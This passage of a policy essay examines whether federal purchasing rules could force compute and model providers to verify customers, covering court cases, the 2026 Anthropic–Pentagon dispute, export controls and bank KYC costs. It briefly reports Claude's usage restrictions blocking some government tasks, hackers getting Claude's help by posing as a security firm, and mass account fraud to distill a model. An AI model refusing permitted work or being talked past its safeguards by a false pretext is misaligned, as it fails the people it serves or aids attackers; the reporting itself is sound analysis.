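An executive order on purchasing must also be consistent with other federal laws. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with employers that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labour law allowed employers to do this. Customer checks could conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what some computing services may tell the government about their customers. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a statute, as it did with Section 889.

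### Conditions outside the funded work

Congress has more freedom than the president to attach conditions to funding, but the Constitution still limits those conditions. A 2003 law on HIV/AIDS funding required most recipients to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that this would make it harder to work with sex workers, whom they were trying to protect from infection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the requirement violated the First Amendment. The government can decide what its money pays for, but it cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

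A rule requiring customer checks mainly regulates conduct, so it should be easier to defend in court. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a whole university could lose federal funding if one part of it denied military recruiters equal access. The Court reasoned that Congress could have required access directly, so it could also make access a condition of funding. By the same logic, if Congress could order every compute provider to verify its customers, it could require this of providers that want federal business. The legal risk would increase if the rule also made a provider endorse an opinion about AI, or put a warning on its own products similar to the conflict-minerals label that a court rejected.

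### Limits on states

States have less freedom than Congress to set purchasing rules, because state rules can conflict with federal law or with the Constitution's protection of interstate trade. Wisconsin barred companies from state contracts for three years if they had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The state argued that it was just choosing its suppliers. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Wisconsin was punishing violations of labour law, a job that Congress had given to a federal board. A state that refused to buy from AI companies with a record of breaking federal export controls might face the same objection.

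In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), a company that shipped logs to Japan challenged Alaska's rule that buyers of state-owned timber must partly process it in the state before exporting it. Four justices concluded that Alaska could set terms for its own timber sales but could not use them to control the separate market for processing. A state that buys cloud services and tells the provider how to treat private customers is open to a similar complaint. However, this part of the opinion lacked a majority, and Alaska's rule plainly favoured local industry. An identity check that applied equally to customers everywhere would be easier to defend.

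*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) is the closest case to a rule about a supplier's other customers. Massachusetts had made it very hard for companies that did business with Burma to win state contracts, usually by treating their bids as 10% higher. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal law overrode the state law, which interfered with the president's control over the pressure on Burma. A state rule against buying from cloud companies with certain Chinese customers would probably fail for the same reason, since federal law already governs exports and sanctions. A general duty to verify customers would be less likely to conflict with federal law.

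The Trump administration has so far been less hostile to state AI purchasing rules than to other state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed White House advisers to draft legislation that would override such laws, but not otherwise lawful state rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI. This exemption should help rules like California's purchasing order. But it applies only to the proposed legislation, so the Justice Department could still sue over a purchasing rule, and it would not save a rule that fails under *Gould* or *Crosby*.

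Federal purchasing can also weaken state laws without formally overriding them. Colorado, for example, passed a law requiring some users of AI to guard against discrimination, but under its March draft GSA might have treated those safeguards as forbidden ideology. Baker Botts pointed out that GSA could have made companies choose between federal contracts and the programmes state law required.

### How a contract dispute became a ban

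US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public account of how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

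In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all the department's AI vendors by telling his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

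Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

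The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

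Hegseth's ban resembled Section 889 in covering business unrelated to any government purchase. A company that sold boots to the Army would have had to stop using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this part of the announcement. Even so, law firms warned clients to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns before any court had ruled. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Those are the company's own figures, produced for a lawsuit.

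### Two statutes and two rulings

The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a different court, and filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under one statute. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a military conflict.

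| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Final ruling by that judge or panel | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

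The different wording explains some of the disagreement. Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert attacks, which did not fit a company that had openly stated its terms. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority read Section 4713 more broadly. It held that a supplier could "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so Anthropic's conduct could make it a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop hostile actors who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

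The courts also saw the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in an overseas military operation. Lin gave these incidents less weight. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the military dispute, an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a vendor, but Amodei confirmed to the department that the company had no objection. Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter, shut down or observe the models once it had delivered them to the department's systems.

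Both courts had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found that it had not, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department still gave it a large contract. The department acted only after negotiations over the contract term failed.

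Lin found illegal retaliation. She relied partly on the risk memo, in which the department complained that Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so accepting the term might not have prevented the designation. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

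The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal triggered the government's response, but weaker evidence that the refusal justified all of it. The D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether the whole response was justified, because it was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain. Lin was also reviewing the order to civilian agencies and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, which are much harder to explain as attempts to secure military systems.

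The litigation continues. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

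For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts and out of subcontractors' work for it, but it cannot stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Cautious contractors may find that simpler than proving that they never use Claude in their defence work, so the narrower exclusion could have some of the effect of the broader ban that Lin rejected.

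### Who should set the limits on government use

The government's best argument is that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the military may lawfully do, and a company that nobody elected should not be able to add its own prohibitions. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it will work, and cannot stop mid-operation to negotiate terms of service. The department said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its prohibitions if officials called for permission in real time. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with the administration, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty, though he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

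Critics mostly accept that the Pentagon can choose another supplier. Lin did too, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. The critics object to the penalties it added. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Yale Journal on Regulation observes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used security law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

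The government's one good argument against simply ending its contracts with Anthropic was that the department would still have had Claude inside other companies' products. But Hegseth's January instruction already offered a solution. If every AI contract requires the model to be available for any lawful use, and contractors have to pass that term to their suppliers, a contractor has to replace any model with other restrictions. This would have protected the department's operations without labelling anyone a security risk. Lin found no sign in the record that officials had seriously considered less intrusive measures, although Section 3252 required them to.

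Neither side's position settles whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Someone could think the punishment was excessive even if they believe the military should be free to use AI for any lawful purpose. People who admire the limits could also worry about companies setting conditions on public policy, since another supplier might choose worse conditions.

### The same demand in other rules

GSA published its March draft in the same week as the designation. The draft's licence was irrevocable, covered "any lawful Government purpose" and would have stopped AI systems from refusing government requests. Baker Botts said this turned the Pentagon's demand to one vendor into a standard term for all vendors. The firm also noted that the draft's requirement for truthful answers conflicted with its ban on refusals, because developers often make a model refuse requests it cannot answer reliably. The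 draft might also have forbidden safeguards that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

GSA narrowed the licence in June, just over three months after proposing the broad version for civilian purchasing. The final clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, so it could override a supplier's usage policy. Hegseth's instruction for military contracts did not depend on GSA.

Defence and intelligence agencies can also act against a supplier under NSPM-11, a June 2026 memorandum that instructs them to end contracts with companies whose pattern of conduct conflicts with its AI policies. This is milder than Hegseth's ban because it covers only work for the agencies themselves. It applies only where the law allows, so contractors keep their existing protections. But "pattern of conduct" is vague, so a supplier cannot easily tell how many refusals would count as a pattern, or whether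 public criticism would make officials see one sooner.

### Protecting suppliers from the buyer

In 2026, the same administration used its spending power to make DNA companies turn away some customers and to punish Anthropic for refusing some uses of its models. A buyer can use purchasing rules to demand fewer safeguards as easily as more, so advocates of customer checks have to consider what a future official could do with the same power. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, some developers may also accept terms they would previously have fought.

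A statute can limit officials, but only if Congress writes it narrowly. Section 889 names the manufacturers whose equipment it bans, so officials have little room to use it against anyone else. But the D.C. Circuit read Section 4713's definition of a supply-chain risk broadly enough to cover a disagreement over contract terms. A law on customer checks could list the required checks, make loss of eligibility the only penalty for failing them, and expressly protect a supplier's right to criticise the government or decline a contract.

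Published standards also limit the buyer, because an official has to identify the requirement that the supplier failed to meet. In Lin's court, the government admitted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only distinctive factor it relied on was a lack of trust. An official could not easily exclude a supplier for lack of trust if the rules listed the requirements and an accredited assessor had confirmed that the supplier met them. Tillipman's proposal for frontier-model testing would give developers similar protection.

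Separating the people who negotiate with a supplier from those who assess it also helps. Emil Michael, who wrote the risk memo about Anthropic, was also conducting the contract talks, although the department's own regulations assigned the assessment to its intelligence under secretary. For customer checks, NIST or an outside assessor could decide whether a supplier complied, much as NIST will verify DNA screeners.

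Public comment can lead to bad terms being removed before they take effect. Federal law generally requires 60 days of comment on purchasing policies with a significant effect outside the agency, but GSA initially allowed 14 days for its March draft, according to Baker Botts. The draft improved considerably once critics had more time. Hegseth announced his ban in a social media post, without a public comment process.

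A right to challenge an exclusion is only useful if it works quickly. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule, while the exclusion stayed in force. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but it lets officials act first when national security requires urgent action. That exception makes sense for a compromised router, which could leak secrets while its maker prepares a reply, but is harder to justify for a dispute over a contract term that the two sides had discussed for months. Congress could require a hearing first unless officials have evidence of an immediate technical threat.

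These protections matter more for customer checks than for most purchasing rules, because a condition covering a supplier's whole business could let an official pressure a cloud company to drop a newspaper or a political opponent as a customer. To reduce this risk, the rule could require the supplier to verify customers and keep records but give the purchasing agency no say over whom the supplier serves. Sanctions and export-control laws would still determine which customers the supplier must refuse.

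## What know-your-customer rules would ask of compute and model providers

A purchasing rule that requires customer checks would need a written standard for whom AI suppliers must check, what they must look for and when they must stop serving someone. The nearest existing examples are an academic proposal from 2023, an unfinished Commerce Department rule, recent export controls and the checks that AI developers already run voluntarily.

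### A scheme for compute providers

Egan and Heim would apply their KYC scheme only to customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. The government would set the threshold, measured in total calculations, and Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Compute providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total without looking at the customer's data.

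The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what outsiders think it took to train GPT-4, and a start-up rents 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The start-up uses about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so it sets off the first warning after 29 days and the second after 46. It reaches the threshold after 58 days, and the provider cuts off its access if it has not passed the checks by then. Few such customers would surprise a provider, because orders that large usually go through a sales team.

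A corporate customer would have to give the provider its registration documents and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also have to identify its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least 25% of it, and give their nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would check these details against government registries. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the computing power for, and the provider would investigate anyone the customer sublet it to.

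The checks would continue after approval. A provider would watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, keep records of customers it accepted and refused, and report any that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, unclear funding, and strong links to a country of concern. Another is a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need, which could alert officials to a sudden advance. The government could order the provider to pause or end a customer's access, which it can't do with a chip that has already left the country.

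Egan and Heim note that the identity check could also stop an AI system from renting computing power for itself, since every customer would have to be a real legal entity. But the check would miss developers that train models in their own data centres, because they have no outside compute provider. Egan and Heim suggest that these companies might have to monitor themselves and keep similar records, which would go beyond usual KYC.

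### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed mandatory customer checks by US companies that rent out servers, storage and other basic computing over the internet. The proposal covered far more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme because it set no minimum amount of computing power. Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme to find out which customers were foreign and verify the identities of those customers and their beneficial owners. It would also have had to certify the programme to Commerce every year.

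The proposal also required providers to report foreign customers training large AI models that could aid cyberattacks. This duty did not cover American customers, so providers would not have had to report a dangerous training run by a company in California.

Resellers complicate any such scheme, because a company that buys computing power in bulk and resells it may look like a single customer. The proposal would have required US providers to make sure that their foreign resellers also ran identification programmes. The duty would have passed from supplier to customer, the opposite direction from a flow-down clause.

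No final rule appears to have followed. The identification programme came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still revive it. The training reports came from President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would be much less necessary if providers already had to make these reports.

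### Export controls on rented chips

Since 2009, the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. The department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wanted to stop this, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

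Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule on exporting and transferring advanced chips. A company needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

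A data centre operator can't tell whether it is near the limit unless it knows who ultimately owns its large customers, so the rule makes some customer checks necessary in practice. But the rule measures how many chips a customer can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim would measure total computing use over time. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would take about two years to reach GPT-4's estimated total.

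The rule also regulates the movement of chips rather than their rental, so a Chinese company may still need no licence to rent chips already installed in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce extend export controls to remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, as Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reported.

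The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still before Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill would mainly give Commerce more authority, so any duty to identify customers would probably depend on the rules Commerce wrote afterwards.

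The US Commerce Department already has an explicit KYC requirement for some data centres in China. Since January 2026, it has been willing to consider exports of chips such as the H200 to China case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule is a precedent for making one company vouch for another's customer checks, although American officials will find it hard to verify what a Chinese data centre does.

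### Checks that model developers already run

Model API providers can learn more than compute providers about what their customers are doing, because they receive each request and generate the answer. Leading developers have used this access to build their own checks.

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring verification from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation must present a government identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name, but it does not establish who owns the organisation. Anthropic addressed ownership in September 2025 by barring companies more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China.

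Developers also give trusted customers more access. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified users do security work that its safeguards might otherwise block. OpenAI has offered a similar programme for biology to vetted research institutions. This resembles the two levels of customer checks at DNA companies.

Identity checks do not catch every malicious customer. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models in attacks on about 30 organisations. The hackers had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were doing legitimate tests. Anthropic discovered the campaign from their activity, then banned the accounts and informed the authorities. A document check might have made this lie harder to maintain, but a government can give its hackers convincing documents.

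Other customers try to copy the model through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had done this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so most of the accounts would probably not have looked suspicious on their own. To find them, a provider has to look for patterns across accounts.

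Congress's response so far is mild. A bipartisan bill would have NIST develop guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Developers' own customer checks remain voluntary, and each company decides how strict to be and what to publish. These checks show that a large developer can verify customers and keep its business, at least when it limits the strictest checks to its riskiest products.

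### Three aims that need different checks

Export control depends mostly on who the customer is. A compute provider that knows a customer's ultimate parent can usually tell whether the customer needs a licence. It still has to measure use to apply a limit such as Commerce's, and it may need to check whether the customer is acting for another company. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. An identity check on Speedmatrix alone might not have revealed Alibaba. The data centre would also have had to ask who was using the chips, or notice where the data went.

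Checking a customer's identity is much less useful for detecting dangerous training runs, because a well-known company with honest owners could train a dangerous model. The provider needs to know how many chips the customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Even then, it would not know whether the finished model was dangerous, and it can be hard to distinguish training a model from running one. Officials can use this data to decide what to investigate, but someone would then have to test the model. A high compute threshold also misses small specialised models, including some that could help with biological or chemical weapons.

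To prevent misuse of a finished model, a developer mainly has to monitor requests. Verifying customers' identities helps it decide who should have access to risky capabilities, and keeps banned users from coming straight back. But a verified customer can still misuse the model, and so can a thief with a verified customer's password. Compute providers can do little about this kind of misuse, because someone running a downloaded model on a few rented chips would use far less compute than any threshold meant for training.

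A purchasing rule that required only identity checks would therefore help most with export control. To serve all three aims, it would need different terms for the two kinds of supplier, such as these:

| Duty | Compute provider | Model API provider |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who needs a full check | Customers near a limit on total use or on chips rented at once | Customers who want risky capabilities, such as advanced hacking |
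| Verify identity | The company, its beneficial owners and its ultimate parent | The same, or an identity document for an individual |
| Ask about purpose | Planned use and any subletting | Evidence of a legitimate need |
| Monitor | Chip-hours, number of chips and how they are connected | Requests, answers and patterns across accounts |
| Report | Matches with a high-risk profile and unexplained jumps in use | Serious misuse and organised copying |
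| Keep records | Customers accepted and refused | The same, plus accounts banned and why |
| Act | Pause or end the service | Remove risky capabilities or ban the account |

These duties would have to cover all of a supplier's customers.

### What banks spend and what they catch

Banks have decades of experience with KYC, and the results are discouraging. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. Ronald Pol, who studies money-laundering policy, estimated in 2020 that the system affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what authorities recovered. Recovered money doesn't account for crimes that the checks deterred, but a system this expensive should still catch more.

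An AI scheme could avoid much of this cost by checking fewer customers. Banks search for suspicious payments among millions of people, whereas few companies train models at the largest scale. If a thorough check cost a hypothetical $20,000, it would add 0.04% to the cost of a $50 million training run. For a customer who spends $2,000 a year, the same check would cost ten times their annual spending.

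Banking also shows how much compliance depends on penalties. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

### Objections to the checks

Small providers would find the checks harder to afford because they have fewer customers to spread the cost of software and staff across. Egan and Heim reply that only providers with enough chips to exceed the threshold would need a full programme, and most of these are large companies. Their argument works for training runs but is weaker for export control, where much smaller data centres could reach the limit of about 760 chips. A government could reduce the burden by offering a free tool for checking names against sanctions lists and company registries.

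Customers may object that the checks invade their privacy. Compute providers can answer that they already have usage data for billing and do not have to see anyone's code. Model API providers have a weaker answer, because they have to examine what customers write in order to detect misuse. They can limit the intrusion by scanning requests automatically and having staff read only the flagged ones.

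Identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. An AI company could have a specialist firm verify its customers, but the Discord case shows that this may only move the risk to that firm. Deleting each document after the check and keeping a record of the result would be safer, though it would leave investigators with less information.

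A determined customer can hide behind a shell company. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as suspicious clients and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the reporting requirement. The 25% ownership test would also miss five partners with 20% each, unless one of them clearly controlled the company. The best reply to these objections is that few customers need enormous amounts of computing power, so officials could investigate many of the doubtful ones individually.

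Customers may also split their orders to stay below a reporting threshold, as some bank customers did when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000. An AI developer could divide its work among several providers, although training is easier on one large group of closely connected chips. To detect this, providers could look for customers they have in common, using cryptographic methods that keep the rest of their customer lists private. Egan and Heim want the government to publish antitrust guidance first, because competitors would be sharing information.

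Any threshold based on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with an eighth as many. Distillation can reduce the computing power needed further. Officials could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would bring in more customers who pose little danger and make the scheme more like customer checks in banking. A purchasing rule should therefore refer to a threshold that a technical agency can update, rather than fix a number in thousands of contracts.

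American providers also worry about losing foreign customers. Since the November export rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This figure is weak evidence about the effect of KYC itself, because the rule restricts whom a data centre may serve and requires new licences for chips bound for five countries. Some of the delayed business may also return once companies get licences. An identity check alone should drive away fewer customers, though those who value secrecy might move to a foreign provider that asks fewer questions.

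Egan and Heim would address this by persuading other countries to adopt similar rules, as governments have done for banks. There are early signs of cooperation on export control. In November 2026 Malaysia advised its data centres not to host or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Checking customers against a list of seven names is much easier than investigating who owns each customer, so Malaysia's advice is only a small step towards a shared KYC standard.

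## Whether purchasing rules could enforce customer checks by compute providers

A government that wanted compute providers to check their customers could try to require it through its own purchases. A hypothetical rule might read:

> Federal agencies, contractors and grantees may rent AI compute only from providers that verify every customer whose use exceeds a set amount, including customers with no connection to the government.

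Verification would consist of the compute provider's duties described above. Nearly all customers would fall below the usage limit. The limit would also cover somewhat smaller models than it appears to, because a developer's experiments count toward it as well as the training run. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments can bring a developer's total use to two to four times what the training run needs.

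Anyone drafting such a rule would have to define "AI compute" almost from scratch. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) found that the Federal Acquisition Regulation still had no definition of cloud computing after its 2025 overhaul. NIST does define "infrastructure as a service", in which the provider runs the servers and the customer manages its own software on them. That definition fits most rented compute, but it doesn't cover cases where an agency buys finished software from a vendor that rents the servers. To cover those cases, the rule would need a flow-down clause, which would require the vendor to pass the requirement on to the company it rents from.

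The rule would achieve its aim only if five premises hold:

- Covered buyers matter enough to the provider that it would rather comply than lose them.
- The rule can bind the provider's conduct towards its other customers.
- Someone can check that the provider complies.
- Customers that the provider rejects have no equally good alternative.
- The government would really walk away from a provider it needs.

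### The difference from synthetic DNA

A compute rule modeled on the DNA rule would differ from it in which customers are checked. A university laboratory with a federal grant is a typical customer of a DNA company, and someone working there could order a dangerous sequence. Even if the company screened only orders from federally funded laboratories, it would still check a large part of its American business, including orders from people who might misuse the DNA.

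The compute customers of concern have no connection to the covered buyers. They include a shell company with a hidden Chinese parent, or an unknown developer training a model that could help hackers. A provider that verified only its federal workloads would confirm the identity of agencies such as NASA, which are not a concern, and learn nothing about these other customers. A limited rule for compute would therefore achieve almost none of its purpose, although a limited rule for DNA would achieve part of its own.

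A purchasing rule for compute providers would also cover a much smaller share of the market. The DNA rule might cover 22% to 30% of purchases worldwide, but the federal government probably accounts for 5% or less of spending on cloud infrastructure.

### How much federal business is worth to a provider

The market research firm Synergy estimates that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). This covers ordinary storage and websites as well as AI processors.

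| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Latest quarterly cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | $46.0 billion |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | $33.2 billion |
| Google | 13% | 16% | $30.7 billion |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | $11.6 billion |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | $7.1 billion |
| SpaceX/xAI | Not listed | 3% | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Not listed | 2% | Not listed |
| CoreWeave | Not listed | 2% | Not listed |

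The companies report their own revenue and define cloud revenue in different ways, so the revenue figures do not match the market shares exactly. CoreWeave is one of the newer firms that specialise in renting out AI processors. Another dozen companies have about 1% each, and half of them are Chinese, including Huawei and Tencent. With Alibaba, the Chinese companies in the ranking have about a tenth of the market.

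There is no official figure for the federal share. GAO judged the government's contract data too imprecise to total and left the amounts out of its report. Deltek, a firm that analyses government contracts, says in *Cloud Computing in the FY 2025 Federal IT Budget Request* (2024) that civilian agencies stopped reporting their actual cloud spending several years ago.

The best available estimates come from market analysts. TBR's *U.S. Federal Cloud Ecosystem Report* (2025) put federal cloud spending at $20 billion to $21 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $107 billion for the last quarter of that fiscal year, or $428 billion at an annual rate. These figures imply a federal share of about 5%.

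This is probably too high, because the federal total includes much more than infrastructure. Deltek found that a quarter of identifiable federal cloud spending in fiscal year 2023, or $4.6 billion, went to engineering work. Software subscriptions are also by far the leading type of cloud service agencies buy, according to Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026). A low estimate would be about 2% of the world market, based on the $8.3 billion agencies requested for cloud-related investment in fiscal year 2025.

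The federal share of worldwide spending also seems to be falling. TBR expects federal spending to pass $30 billion by fiscal year 2028, which implies growth of about 14% a year, while the world market has just grown by 55%. If federal spending reached about $23 billion in fiscal year 2026, it would equal roughly 3.5% of annualized third-quarter worldwide spending.

A covered share of 3% is therefore a reasonable assumption for an average large provider, though no source gives a figure for any one company. The inputs to the earlier model are then yearly revenue R = 100, margin m = 0.4, covered share s = 0.03, fixed cost of compliance F = 0.1, and running cost k = 0.01. All of these except the covered share are only illustrative.

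A provider that refuses to comply loses its federal sales and earns 0.4 × 97 = 38.8. Under an entity-wide condition, it can keep those sales only by checking all its large customers. If that costs it a fraction L of its other sales, it earns:

0.39 × (100 − 97L) − 0.1 = 38.9 − 37.83L

Federal customers bring in a margin of 1.2, and compliance uses up 1.1 of it before any customers leave, so the provider keeps only 0.1. Complying therefore beats refusing only if L, the share of other sales lost, is below 0.1 ÷ 37.83, or about 0.26%, which is less than $3 of every $1,000.

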